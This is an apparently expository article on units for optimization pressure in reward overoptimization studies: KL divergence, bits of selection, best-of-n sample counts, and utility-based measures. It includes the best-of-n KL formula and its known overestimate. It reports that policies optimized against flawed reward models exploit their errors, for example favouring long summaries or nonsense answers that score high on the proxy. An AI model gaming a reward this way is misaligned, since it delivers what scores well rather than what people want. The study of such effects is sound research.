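# Units of optimization pressure in reward overoptimization: sample counts, bits of selection and KL divergence

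## What an overoptimization curve plots

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, warning that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, exam marks and knowledge of a subject usually go together, but Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a student with a strong enough incentive to score well may also cheat, which raises the mark without increasing the student's knowledge.

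*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, so sets a threshold on a proxy for it and permits only states of the world that reach the threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure and makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal, for two reasons. A high proxy value is partly due to luck or measurement error, so stricter selection selects for noise as well as for the true goal. Very high proxy values also tend to occur in unusual circumstances, where the old relation between proxy and goal may no longer hold.

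An overoptimization curve plots the gold reward on the vertical axis against optimization pressure on the horizontal axis. The gold reward is a score that stands for what machine-learning researchers really want from a system, and optimization pressure is how hard they have optimized the system for another score, the proxy reward. Typically, as the pressure increases, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where further optimization of the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. Optimization pressure has no obvious unit.

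### Reward models, policies and two ways to optimize

In work on language models, the proxy reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a reward model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries, and fitted the model so that the difference between two summaries' scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Since only differences between scores matter, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

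A reward model of this kind is fairly accurate but has systematic biases. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also made the summary shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model used for this test gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time, because the model was biased towards length. Optimizing hard against such a model is therefore likely to produce long summaries.

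The policy is the language model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimization. In the summarization work, it was a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, but the selected responses follow their own distribution, which can be treated as an optimized policy. A larger n finds higher proxy rewards, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that it also makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

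Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The penalty's coefficient, β, determined how far the policy would move before further gains in reward no longer outweighed the added penalty.

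### KL divergence

The penalty in that work rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the most common unit on the horizontal axis. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the reference policy. For a single prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. In words: draw a response from the optimized policy, work out how many times more likely it is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over many draws. Experimenters then average the result over many prompts. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give one in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

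Suppose a prompt allows just two answers, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. The proxy reward is higher for the long answer, and optimization raises that answer's probability to 0.9. The long answer is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and the short one 0.2 times as likely. The divergence is

0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

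or 0.531 bits. If optimization goes on until the policy always gives the long answer, the divergence reaches ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly one bit. It can go no higher with this prompt and this preference, because there is no probability left to move.

The order of the two policies matters. Reversing them in the first calculation, so that the average runs over the reference policy's answers, gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it one. By convention, overoptimization researchers average over the optimized policy's answers.

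### The experiment that set the pattern

Stiennon and colleagues had already drawn an early version of the curve with human judges. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty coefficient, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Each point on such a curve requires a fresh round of human judgments, and detecting small differences between points takes many of them.

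Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing human judges with a reward model. They took a model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. On the remaining 90,000 they trained a series of smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy imitates the gold model roughly as a real reward model imitates human judgments.

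For their main curves, Gao and colleagues optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and, separately, PPO. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. For best-of-n, they chose a formula for the curve using runs up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with a run up to n = 60,000. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

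*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plots the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gold reward rises and then falls under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and a simple formula with two coefficients fits each curve closely.

The averages hide a good deal of mess. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n sampling picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy model of 12 million parameters:

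| n | Gist of the chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

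The right answer turns up by n = 10, but by n = 30 the proxy selects nonsense instead. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table while the gold reward jumps about, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The model used as the gold standard also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge in the last row. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up captures the gap between a reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

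*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. It keeps the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate".

The convention of measuring optimization by KL divergence has a rather casual origin. A 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling already used it for "how much optimization we have done". A reader of the forum announcement *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* asked why Gao and colleagues had chosen it over, say, the number of training episodes, and the reply was that they mostly used it because earlier work on reinforcement learning did. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) then described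 KL divergence as "measuring the degree of optimization" without further argument. This history doesn't make KL divergence a bad unit, but it does mean that the case for it is worth checking.

### What else could go on the horizontal axis

KL divergence has several rivals, and most of them have appeared in print.

- The sample count n is the obvious choice for best-of-n sampling, since it is the number the experimenter sets. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in this way to compare what happens under light and heavy optimization of different metrics.
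- Bits of selection count how small a slice of the reference policy's outputs survives. Keeping the better half by proxy reward is one bit of selection, the best quarter two bits, and so on.
- KL divergence itself applies to any optimizer that turns one probability distribution into another.
- Its square root gives a curve a sensible shape near the origin. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, who study robots that plan by searching against a learned reward, prove that for a small amount of search the gain in true reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and on that ground call it "the natural axis".
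- Training steps, or calls to the reward model, come free with any training log. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, plots rewards this way: over about 15,000 reward calls the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hovered near zero.
- The proxy reward can serve as its own axis, with gold reward plotted directly against it. Gao and colleagues drew this plot as well.

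Optimization pressure can also be measured by the strength of whatever restrains the optimizer. Karwowski and colleagues, who work with small simulated environments instead of language models, define it as e^(−α), which lies between 0 and 1, where α is the weight on a term that favours randomness in the policy. True reward dropped along this axis in 19.3% of their experiments, so the rise and fall is common but not inevitable.

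### Four tests for a unit

Choosing among these units requires criteria for a good one. The forum post *Optimisation Measures* likewise sets out requirements for a measure of optimization before proposing any. One of its proposals counts only the smallest KL divergence that would have achieved a result at least as good, and treats any further divergence as wasted. That proposal requires a way to rank results, and the difficulty is whether to rank them by proxy reward or gold reward. Four questions cover what users of overoptimization curves want from the horizontal axis.

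1. Can one compute it without the gold reward? Outside synthetic experiments there is no gold model to consult. A developer has the proxy, the two policies and a training log, and a unit that required anything more could describe a finished experiment but could not help anyone decide when to stop.

2. Does it rise with effort? Drawing more samples, training for longer or loosening a penalty should all increase the value. If the unit stands still while the optimizer keeps working, policies that differ a great deal end up at the same place on the axis.

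3. Does the same value mean the same thing for different optimizers? Two curves on one axis invite a comparison, and the comparison is fair only if a given value stands for the same amount of pressure on both. Training steps are a clear failure here. A step with a high learning rate moves a policy further than a step with a low one, and best-of-n sampling has no training steps at all.

4. Does a small value limit the harm? Harm here means how far the gold reward can fall below the level of the reference policy. Much of the practical weight rests on this question, because developers use the unit as a leash. Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus recipe of keeping the optimized policy within a KL budget, an upper limit on its divergence from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave a similar reason for their penalty, which was meant to keep the policy from producing outputs too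 unlike those the reward model had seen in training. Either measure works as a safeguard only if a policy with a small KL divergence cannot also be a very bad one.

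## Counting selection in bits

Researchers were counting optimization in bits well before there were reward models to optimize against. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, wanted a number for how strongly a person, a chess program or any other process steers events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To get it, rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome that actually came about, and find the probability of doing at least that well with no optimizer at work. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

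bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Here P is the baseline, the distribution of outcomes without optimization. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the baseline scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and one in the top millionth scores 19.9 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of the baseline that does at least as well.

Bits of selection can still be counted when outcomes tie. *Draft introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) uses three tosses of a fair coin, where more heads is better. Three heads has a probability of 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. Half of all results have at least two heads, so exactly two heads scores 1 bit. Seven in eight have at least one head, so exactly one head scores 0.19 bits, and three tails scores zero.

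Yudkowsky took the logarithm because optimized results are usually so improbable that plain fractions are inconvenient. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add the bits from independent achievements. Hitting a one-in-four target on one task and a one-in-eight target on an unrelated task has a baseline probability of 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

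All of this carries over to language models. The outcomes are responses, the proxy reward ranks them, and the reference policy supplies the baseline.

### From a threshold to a KL divergence

Suppose a developer draws responses from the reference policy π₀ and keeps only those whose proxy reward meets a threshold. If S is the set of responses that meet the threshold and π₀(S) is the probability that a single draw lands in S, then the bits of selection are −log₂ π₀(S). OpenAI's 2022 post on best-of-n sampling notes that this number is also a KL divergence.

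The surviving responses keep their odds relative to one another, and their probabilities must again add up to one. Each therefore grows by the same factor:

π(y) = π₀(y) / π₀(S) for y in S, and π(y) = 0 otherwise.

So the log-ratio log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) equals −log π₀(S) for every response that the new policy can produce. KL divergence is the average of that log-ratio, and the average of a constant is the constant:

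KL(π ‖ π₀) = −log π₀(S).

With base-2 logarithms, the result is the number of bits of selection. Ten bits is 6.93 nats, and a KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to keeping the best response in about 22,000. In the earlier example with a short and a long answer, always giving the long one is one bit of selection, because π₀(S) = 1/2.

Plain threshold selection has the smallest KL divergence from π₀ of any policy that produces only responses in S. Let π′ be another such policy, one that favours some of these responses over others. Its divergence is KL(π′ ‖ π₀) = KL(π′ ‖ π) − log π₀(S). The first term is never negative, so the divergence is at least that of plain threshold selection. A policy at 3 bits therefore can't produce only responses from the top thousandth, which requires at least about 10 bits.

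Because the log-ratio is constant under threshold selection, no response becomes more than 1/π₀(S) times as likely as before. After 10 bits of selection, a mistake that the reference policy makes once in a million responses occurs at most about once in a thousand. For most other policies, KL divergence is only an average, and the probability of some responses can grow by much more than the average suggests. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of different responses by different factors, so the trained policy has a KL divergence but usually no set S and therefore, strictly speaking, no bits of selection. Best-of-n sampling approximates threshold selection, although its KL divergence is up to one nat smaller than that of keeping the top 1/n of responses.

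Work on Goodhart's law often models optimization as threshold selection. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator is one example, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* cites an earlier proof that treats optimization as conditioning on a minimum score. Bits here measure how severe the selection is, not how much information the proxy carries about the gold reward.

Yudkowsky's score differs slightly from bits of selection because it is computed for an outcome rather than a threshold. A single response drawn from the reference policy without selection has an expected score of one nat, or about 1.44 bits, because the share of the baseline that does at least as well is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Altair noticed that even the median state scores one bit, and felt uneasy about it. He proposes scoring only the difference between two states, so that the choice of zero doesn't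 matter, as with voltage. Threshold selection avoids the problem because a threshold that excludes nothing counts as zero bits.

### Choosing the baseline

Every such score depends on the baseline. A discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) concerns a robot that tidies rooms. If the room would be tidy without the robot only once in 2,048 times, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If a cleaner comes every other day, so that the room would be tidy half the time anyway, the same work by the robot scores one bit.

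The size of the outcome space also affects the bit count, and a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that it matters more than anything else. Suppose a program has to print the smallest number it can, and it prints zero. If the printer has ten digits and every number is equally likely under the baseline, the program scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66, although the task is no harder.

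The baseline also depends on what the observer knows. Altair imagines space probes landing on a cloudy planet and then rolling towards one another. Observers who expect level ground would see a coincidence worth many bits, but the bits disappear once they learn that the probes landed in a crater. One critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically", because the baseline has to encode whatever makes a task hard. For example, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The reply was that one can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in only once, and comparing the results.

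That works for rooms but less well for a single event. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* quotes an example from the essay *Meaning and Agency*, in which a friend drives someone through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction, but the passenger believes that the friend is competent and will get there. Building the baseline requires removing the friend's competence from the passenger's beliefs while leaving the rest in place, and there is no general method for doing that. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) adds another free choice for processes with no natural end, which is when to score the outcome.

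Most of this difficulty goes away for language models because the reference policy is a program. Anyone with access can sample from it, and it assigns a definite probability to every response, so nobody has to imagine what would have happened without the optimizer.

The number of bits also depends on the starting model. Suppose a raw pretrained model writes a well-formed summary once in 1,024 attempts, and a version trained on human summaries does so half the time. Keeping only the well-formed summaries gives a distribution 10 bits from the pretrained model but one bit from the trained version. Stiennon and colleagues started from a trained version. A curve that starts from a pretrained model has a different zero point, so the same number of bits means something different on the two curves.

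### Rank, size and effort

Yudkowsky's score depends on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. With three outcomes equally likely under the baseline, reaching the middle one is worth 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by luck, not how good it is. An AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find but is only slightly better than a human's is, in his view, "not one to fear". A commenter answered that this is a property of the problem, not a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of what is possible, one bit of selection is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1%.

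The commenter seems to be right about overoptimization curves. The vertical axis already shows how good the results are, so a horizontal axis that also depended on quality would mix up the two things the plot is meant to separate. Ignoring size also suits reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Threshold selection at a given number of bits keeps the same responses under any transformation of the proxy reward that preserves their order.

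When outcomes vary, however, an action can score more bits and still have a worse average result, even if the ranking is correct and no flawed proxy is involved. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so it is worth 3 on average and scores 0.58 bits. A second action produces the worst outcome half the time and the best half the time. It is worth only 2 on average but scores 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0.

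With a uniform baseline over the numbers between 0 and 1, only the single best number scores infinity. Every other number also has probability zero, but its score is finite because the calculation includes all numbers at least as good. Altair accepts the infinite score, reasoning that hitting the best number exactly by chance would be infinitely surprising.

A policy that always returns the same number, even a mediocre one, has infinite KL divergence from a continuous baseline, because the baseline gives any single number probability zero. Language models avoid both infinite KL divergence and unlimited bits of selection because text is made of discrete tokens. If the reference policy gives the highest-scoring response a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, selection on the proxy can use at most 200 bits.

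A more serious complaint is that an easy process can score as high as a hard one. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one critic noted that exhaustive search gets the maximum score, since it always finds the best outcome eventually. Armstrong replied that the measure already accounts for time limits, because a search that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores zero. Another commenter compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient general method. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, a pocket calculator scores as many bits as a machine that solves the logic problem efficiently, even though such a machine would transform computing.

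Yudkowsky didn't think the measure should capture difficulty. He argued that how impressive a solution looks to people depends on how people search, and that this more complicated quantity should be built on top of the simple one. When a reader wanted harder searches to count for more, he replied that playing checkers would then take no optimization power, because a program can now play perfect checkers by rote.

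A later comment on the same essay separates *power*, what an observer sees an optimizer achieve, from *effort*, the resources the search uses, and takes the everyday phrase "applying optimization pressure" to mean effort. The distinction matters for overoptimization curves because the same number of bits can take different amounts of effort. Rejection sampling draws responses until one clears the threshold, so b bits of selection take 2ᵇ draws on average, or about a thousand draws per response for ten bits and a million for twenty. A policy trained to give the same responses needs only one draw for each, but the number of bits doesn't show how much effort the training took.

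### Putting utility into the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its sequel *Optimisation Measures* look for a measure that does take size into account. The sizes come from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, so that uncertain prospects can be ranked by their average utility. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a good measure should give the same answer before and after.

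The simplest candidate uses a share of expected utility in place of a share of probability. It is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured from the worst possible outcome. Another candidate, which *Optimisation Measures* adapts from a 2012 proposal by Altair, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility.

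*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2021) defines optimization in terms of codes. An efficient code describes a state of probability q(x) in −log₂ q(x) bits, so likely states get short descriptions and unlikely states get long ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter e. Wentworth chooses q to describe an imaginary world in which the desired states are common. To optimize is then to change the real world so that its description in this code gets shorter. For example, if the code is designed for a world full of houses, turning a pile of lumber into a house saves bits.

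Any utility function u can take this form. If q(x) is proportional to 2 to the power u(x), the description length of x is −u(x) plus a constant, so shortening the average description is the same as raising expected utility. The average length equals the entropy of the actual outcomes plus their KL divergence from q. This divergence is measured from the goal, q, and shrinks as optimization succeeds, whereas the divergence on an overoptimization curve is measured from the starting point and grows.

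The last candidate, Scott Garrabrant's, counts only the smallest KL divergence needed for a result at least as good. It takes the divergence in the reverse order, so the average is over the baseline's outcomes.

To compare the measures, suppose an optimizer discards the worst of the three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 and leaves the other two at 50% each. The table gives each measure's value for the original utilities and after three changes that ought to make no difference.

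| Measure | Utilities 0, 3, 4 | All multiplied by 10 | 100 added to all | An impossible outcome worth −1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged over outcomes | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Share of value, in bits | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Gain relative to baseline utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Description length saved, in bits | 1.17 | 11.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
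| Smallest sufficient divergence, in bits | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The share of value changes when someone adds a terrible outcome that can never happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says this can push the score arbitrarily low, which looks like a slip. In the formula, a sufficiently terrible outcome makes the real ones look about equally valuable by comparison, so the score rises until it matches Yudkowsky's. Altair's ratio depends on where the zero of utility lies.

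Description length depends on the scale of the utility function, because one bit saved is one unit of utility gained, so changing the units changes the number of bits. Wentworth had noted this free scale factor, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives it as a reason not to use description length to measure optimization in bits.

One of Wentworth's readers raised a different problem by imagining a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, a quarter of them hateful and the rest fine. Avoiding the hateful quarter shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however important it is to avoid those states. Wentworth replied that this is as it should be, because most states are acceptable and the target is easy to hit. The same reader then described ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row are equally specific targets, about 44 bits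 each, but lifting the rocks to the top takes far more work. Wentworth answered that energy is scarce and useful elsewhere, so a complete account of the world would include what is given up by spending it. That may be correct, but it means the difference between the two rows can't be measured from the wall alone.

Garrabrant's measure gives the same value in every column, but it can be infinite even when the selection needed is small. Always getting the better of two equally likely outcomes takes one bit of selection, yet the smallest sufficient divergence is infinite because the reversed average includes an outcome that the optimized distribution never produces. The measure's value for a coin toss between two actions is also not necessarily halfway between its values for the two actions.

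*Optimisation Measures* proves that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. It requires a score to vary continuously, not depend on the zero or scale of utility, equal zero when expected utility hasn't changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average properly over mixtures. Any score that meets all these conditions is expected utility itself, with the zero set at the baseline and some convention for the scale. Yudkowsky's score fails three of them. For instance, it isn't continuous, because if the middle outcome's utility rises until it ties with the best, the best outcome's score drops abruptly from 1.58 bits to 0.58. The proof leaves open scales that depend on the baseline in some subtler way, and the post treats its result as moderately strong but not conclusive evidence that the search for a better measure will fail. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues,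 2024) has since defined a measure that can use a known utility function, but it measures how goal-directed a system is.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that a measure based on utility shouldn't use bits at all. Utilities under the baseline can have any distribution, so a score that varies smoothly with utility generally won't behave like the logarithm of a probability. The commenter suggested counting how many standard deviations the result lies above the baseline mean, if the baseline's standard deviation is finite, or, if utility has a maximum, using a linear scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the maximum. Gao and colleagues already use standard deviations this way, but for the gold reward on the vertical axis.

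## Sample counts and the KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling sets a number of draws instead of a threshold. The best of n responses usually comes from somewhere near the top 1/n of the reference policy's output, so a natural guess is that its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n. In its 2022 post, OpenAI described this guess as roughly correct and gave the exact answer, in nats, as

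KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose for now that no two responses have the same proxy reward and that each response on its own has a negligible probability.

1. Give every response a quantile u, the share of the reference policy's output that has a lower proxy reward. A response with u = 0.9 beats 90% of that output. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout.
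2. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The winner's density is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The log-ratio of the two densities is log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1)·log u.
4. KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over winners. Integration by parts gives the average of log u as ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u du = −1/n, where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The total is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n.

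Each quantile belongs to one response, so the divergence between quantiles is also the divergence between policies. It depends only on n. The language model doesn't affect it, and neither does the size of the rewards, because best-of-n uses only their order. An experimenter can therefore calculate the horizontal coordinate before sampling any responses.

| n | log n (nats) | KL (nats) | KL (bits) |
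|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

For all but the smallest n, the divergence is about one nat below log n. Keeping exactly the top 1/n of responses would multiply each survivor's probability by n, for a divergence of log n. Best-of-n is less strict, because about 37% of the time none of the n draws lands in the top 1/n and the winner comes from below it. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ reaches n only at the very top of the range and falls to about n/e at the edge of the top 1/n. For large n, the log-ratio is close to log n − n(1 − u). The term n(1 − u) is the winner's distance from the top in units of 1/n, and it averages about 1, so the divergence is about log n − 1. In terms of bits of selection, best-of-1,000 is equivalent to keeping the top 1 in 368 responses.

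Since n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was.

Each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of samples best-of-n needs by about 2.7, so OpenAI considered the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

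### From a footnote to a convention

The formula seems to have entered this literature through a footnote in Stiennon and colleagues' appendix, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n without proof. They were comparing metrics using best-of-n, with n up to 2,048 (6.6 nats by the formula), and wanted to know how far the results had moved from the supervised baseline.

Later papers treated the formula as an equality. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists KL divergences from GPT-3 in one column of a table, with 0.55 nats for a model fine-tuned on human summaries and 3.17 nats for best-of-64. The researchers measured the first figure by sampling from the fine-tuned model and comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to each text, but they calculated the second directly from the formula.

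Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, which can be far smaller.

### What goes wrong when responses repeat

Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, like the prompt with a short and a long answer in the first section. One answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore

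KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. However large n becomes, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula goes on rising forever.

The next table compares the formula with exact divergences, in nats, for reference policies that choose evenly among 2, 10 or 10,000 responses.

| n | Formula | 10,000 responses | 10 responses | 2 responses |
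|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 9.19 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

The error comes from treating each response as a point on the quantile scale, where a response with probability p takes up an interval of width p. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n selects the response with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. All copies of the response are the same text, so they share a single probability ratio, (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a). The derivation used n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, which rises across the interval as if some copies were better than others. The formula therefore includes divergence from ranking identical texts, which a reward model cannot do because it gives them the same score. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's excess for each response is the response's probability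 of selection times a KL divergence, so it is never negative.

They also bound the excess by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference policy produce the same response. If no response has a probability above δ, this bound is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long responses usually meet this condition. For example, if the most likely 40-token summary has a probability of one half per token, its total probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, and even at n = 60,000 the excess is less than 0.01 nats.

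The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 100, the bound allows the formula to exceed the true divergence by nearly 2 nats, but the actual excess is under 0.00001 nats. In practice the formula works when n is well below 1/ε, where ε is the reference policy's probability of giving the winning response. When n is far above 1/ε, the excess grows like log(nε), because the true divergence can't exceed log(1/ε), the value for a policy that always gives the top response.

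The formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence on short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on Gemma, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters, using the model's own log-probability of a response as the reward. On "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at n of about 20. If the model gave its most likely answer 90% of the time, for instance, the divergence could not exceed 0.11 nats, but the formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20.

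Another of their examples has five possible responses. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence climbs to about 1.4 nats, the value for always choosing the best of the four common responses, and then stays nearly level until n is large enough for the rare response to turn up. At n = 100 it is 1.41 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. When n is several times 10,000, it is approaching 9.2 nats. The policy itself hardly changes over the plateau, so the divergence describes the situation there better than n does, even though the second test for a unit is that it should rise with effort.

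Overoptimization curves average over prompts, and a set of prompts can mix both kinds. If half of them allowed two equally likely answers and the other half were open-ended, the true average at n = 1,000 would be 3.3 nats, not the 5.9 that the formula gives. Published best-of-n curves therefore lie too far to the right, or at best in the right place. As Beirami and colleagues note, this makes earlier comparisons conservative, since best-of-n gets at least as much reward per nat as the plots show. The formula is also safe to use for keeping KL divergence under a limit. A developer who wants to stay below 3 nats can use n = 53, the largest n for which the formula gives less than 3, and be sure that the true KL divergence is also below 3.

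### Estimating the true value

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for cases where the formula is loose. It needs one extra piece of information, the probability ε that the reference policy gives to the response that won. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. Write q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that n draws all miss that response. The estimate is

d = (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/ε) + q·(log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n).

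The first term covers the case where the winner is the top response, and correctly gives that response a single probability ratio. The second term applies the original derivation to the rest of the quantile range. When ε is tiny, d is close to the formula's value, and when n is much larger than 1/ε, d is close to log(1/ε).

In the two-answer example with n = 4, ε is 1/2 whichever answer is selected, and q is 1/16. The estimate is 0.50 nats, the true value is 0.46, and the formula gives 0.64. By n = 64, the estimate and the true value agree to two decimal places.

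An experimenter would compute d for each winner and average over many prompts. The estimate always lies between zero and the formula, so it is at least as tight an upper limit as the formula, provided it doesn't fall below the true value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never does. Tens of thousands of randomly generated cases are consistent with the conjecture, but it is unproven. The estimate can be noisy when a rare response decides the outcome, as in the example with five responses, because ε depends heavily on whether that response was sampled.

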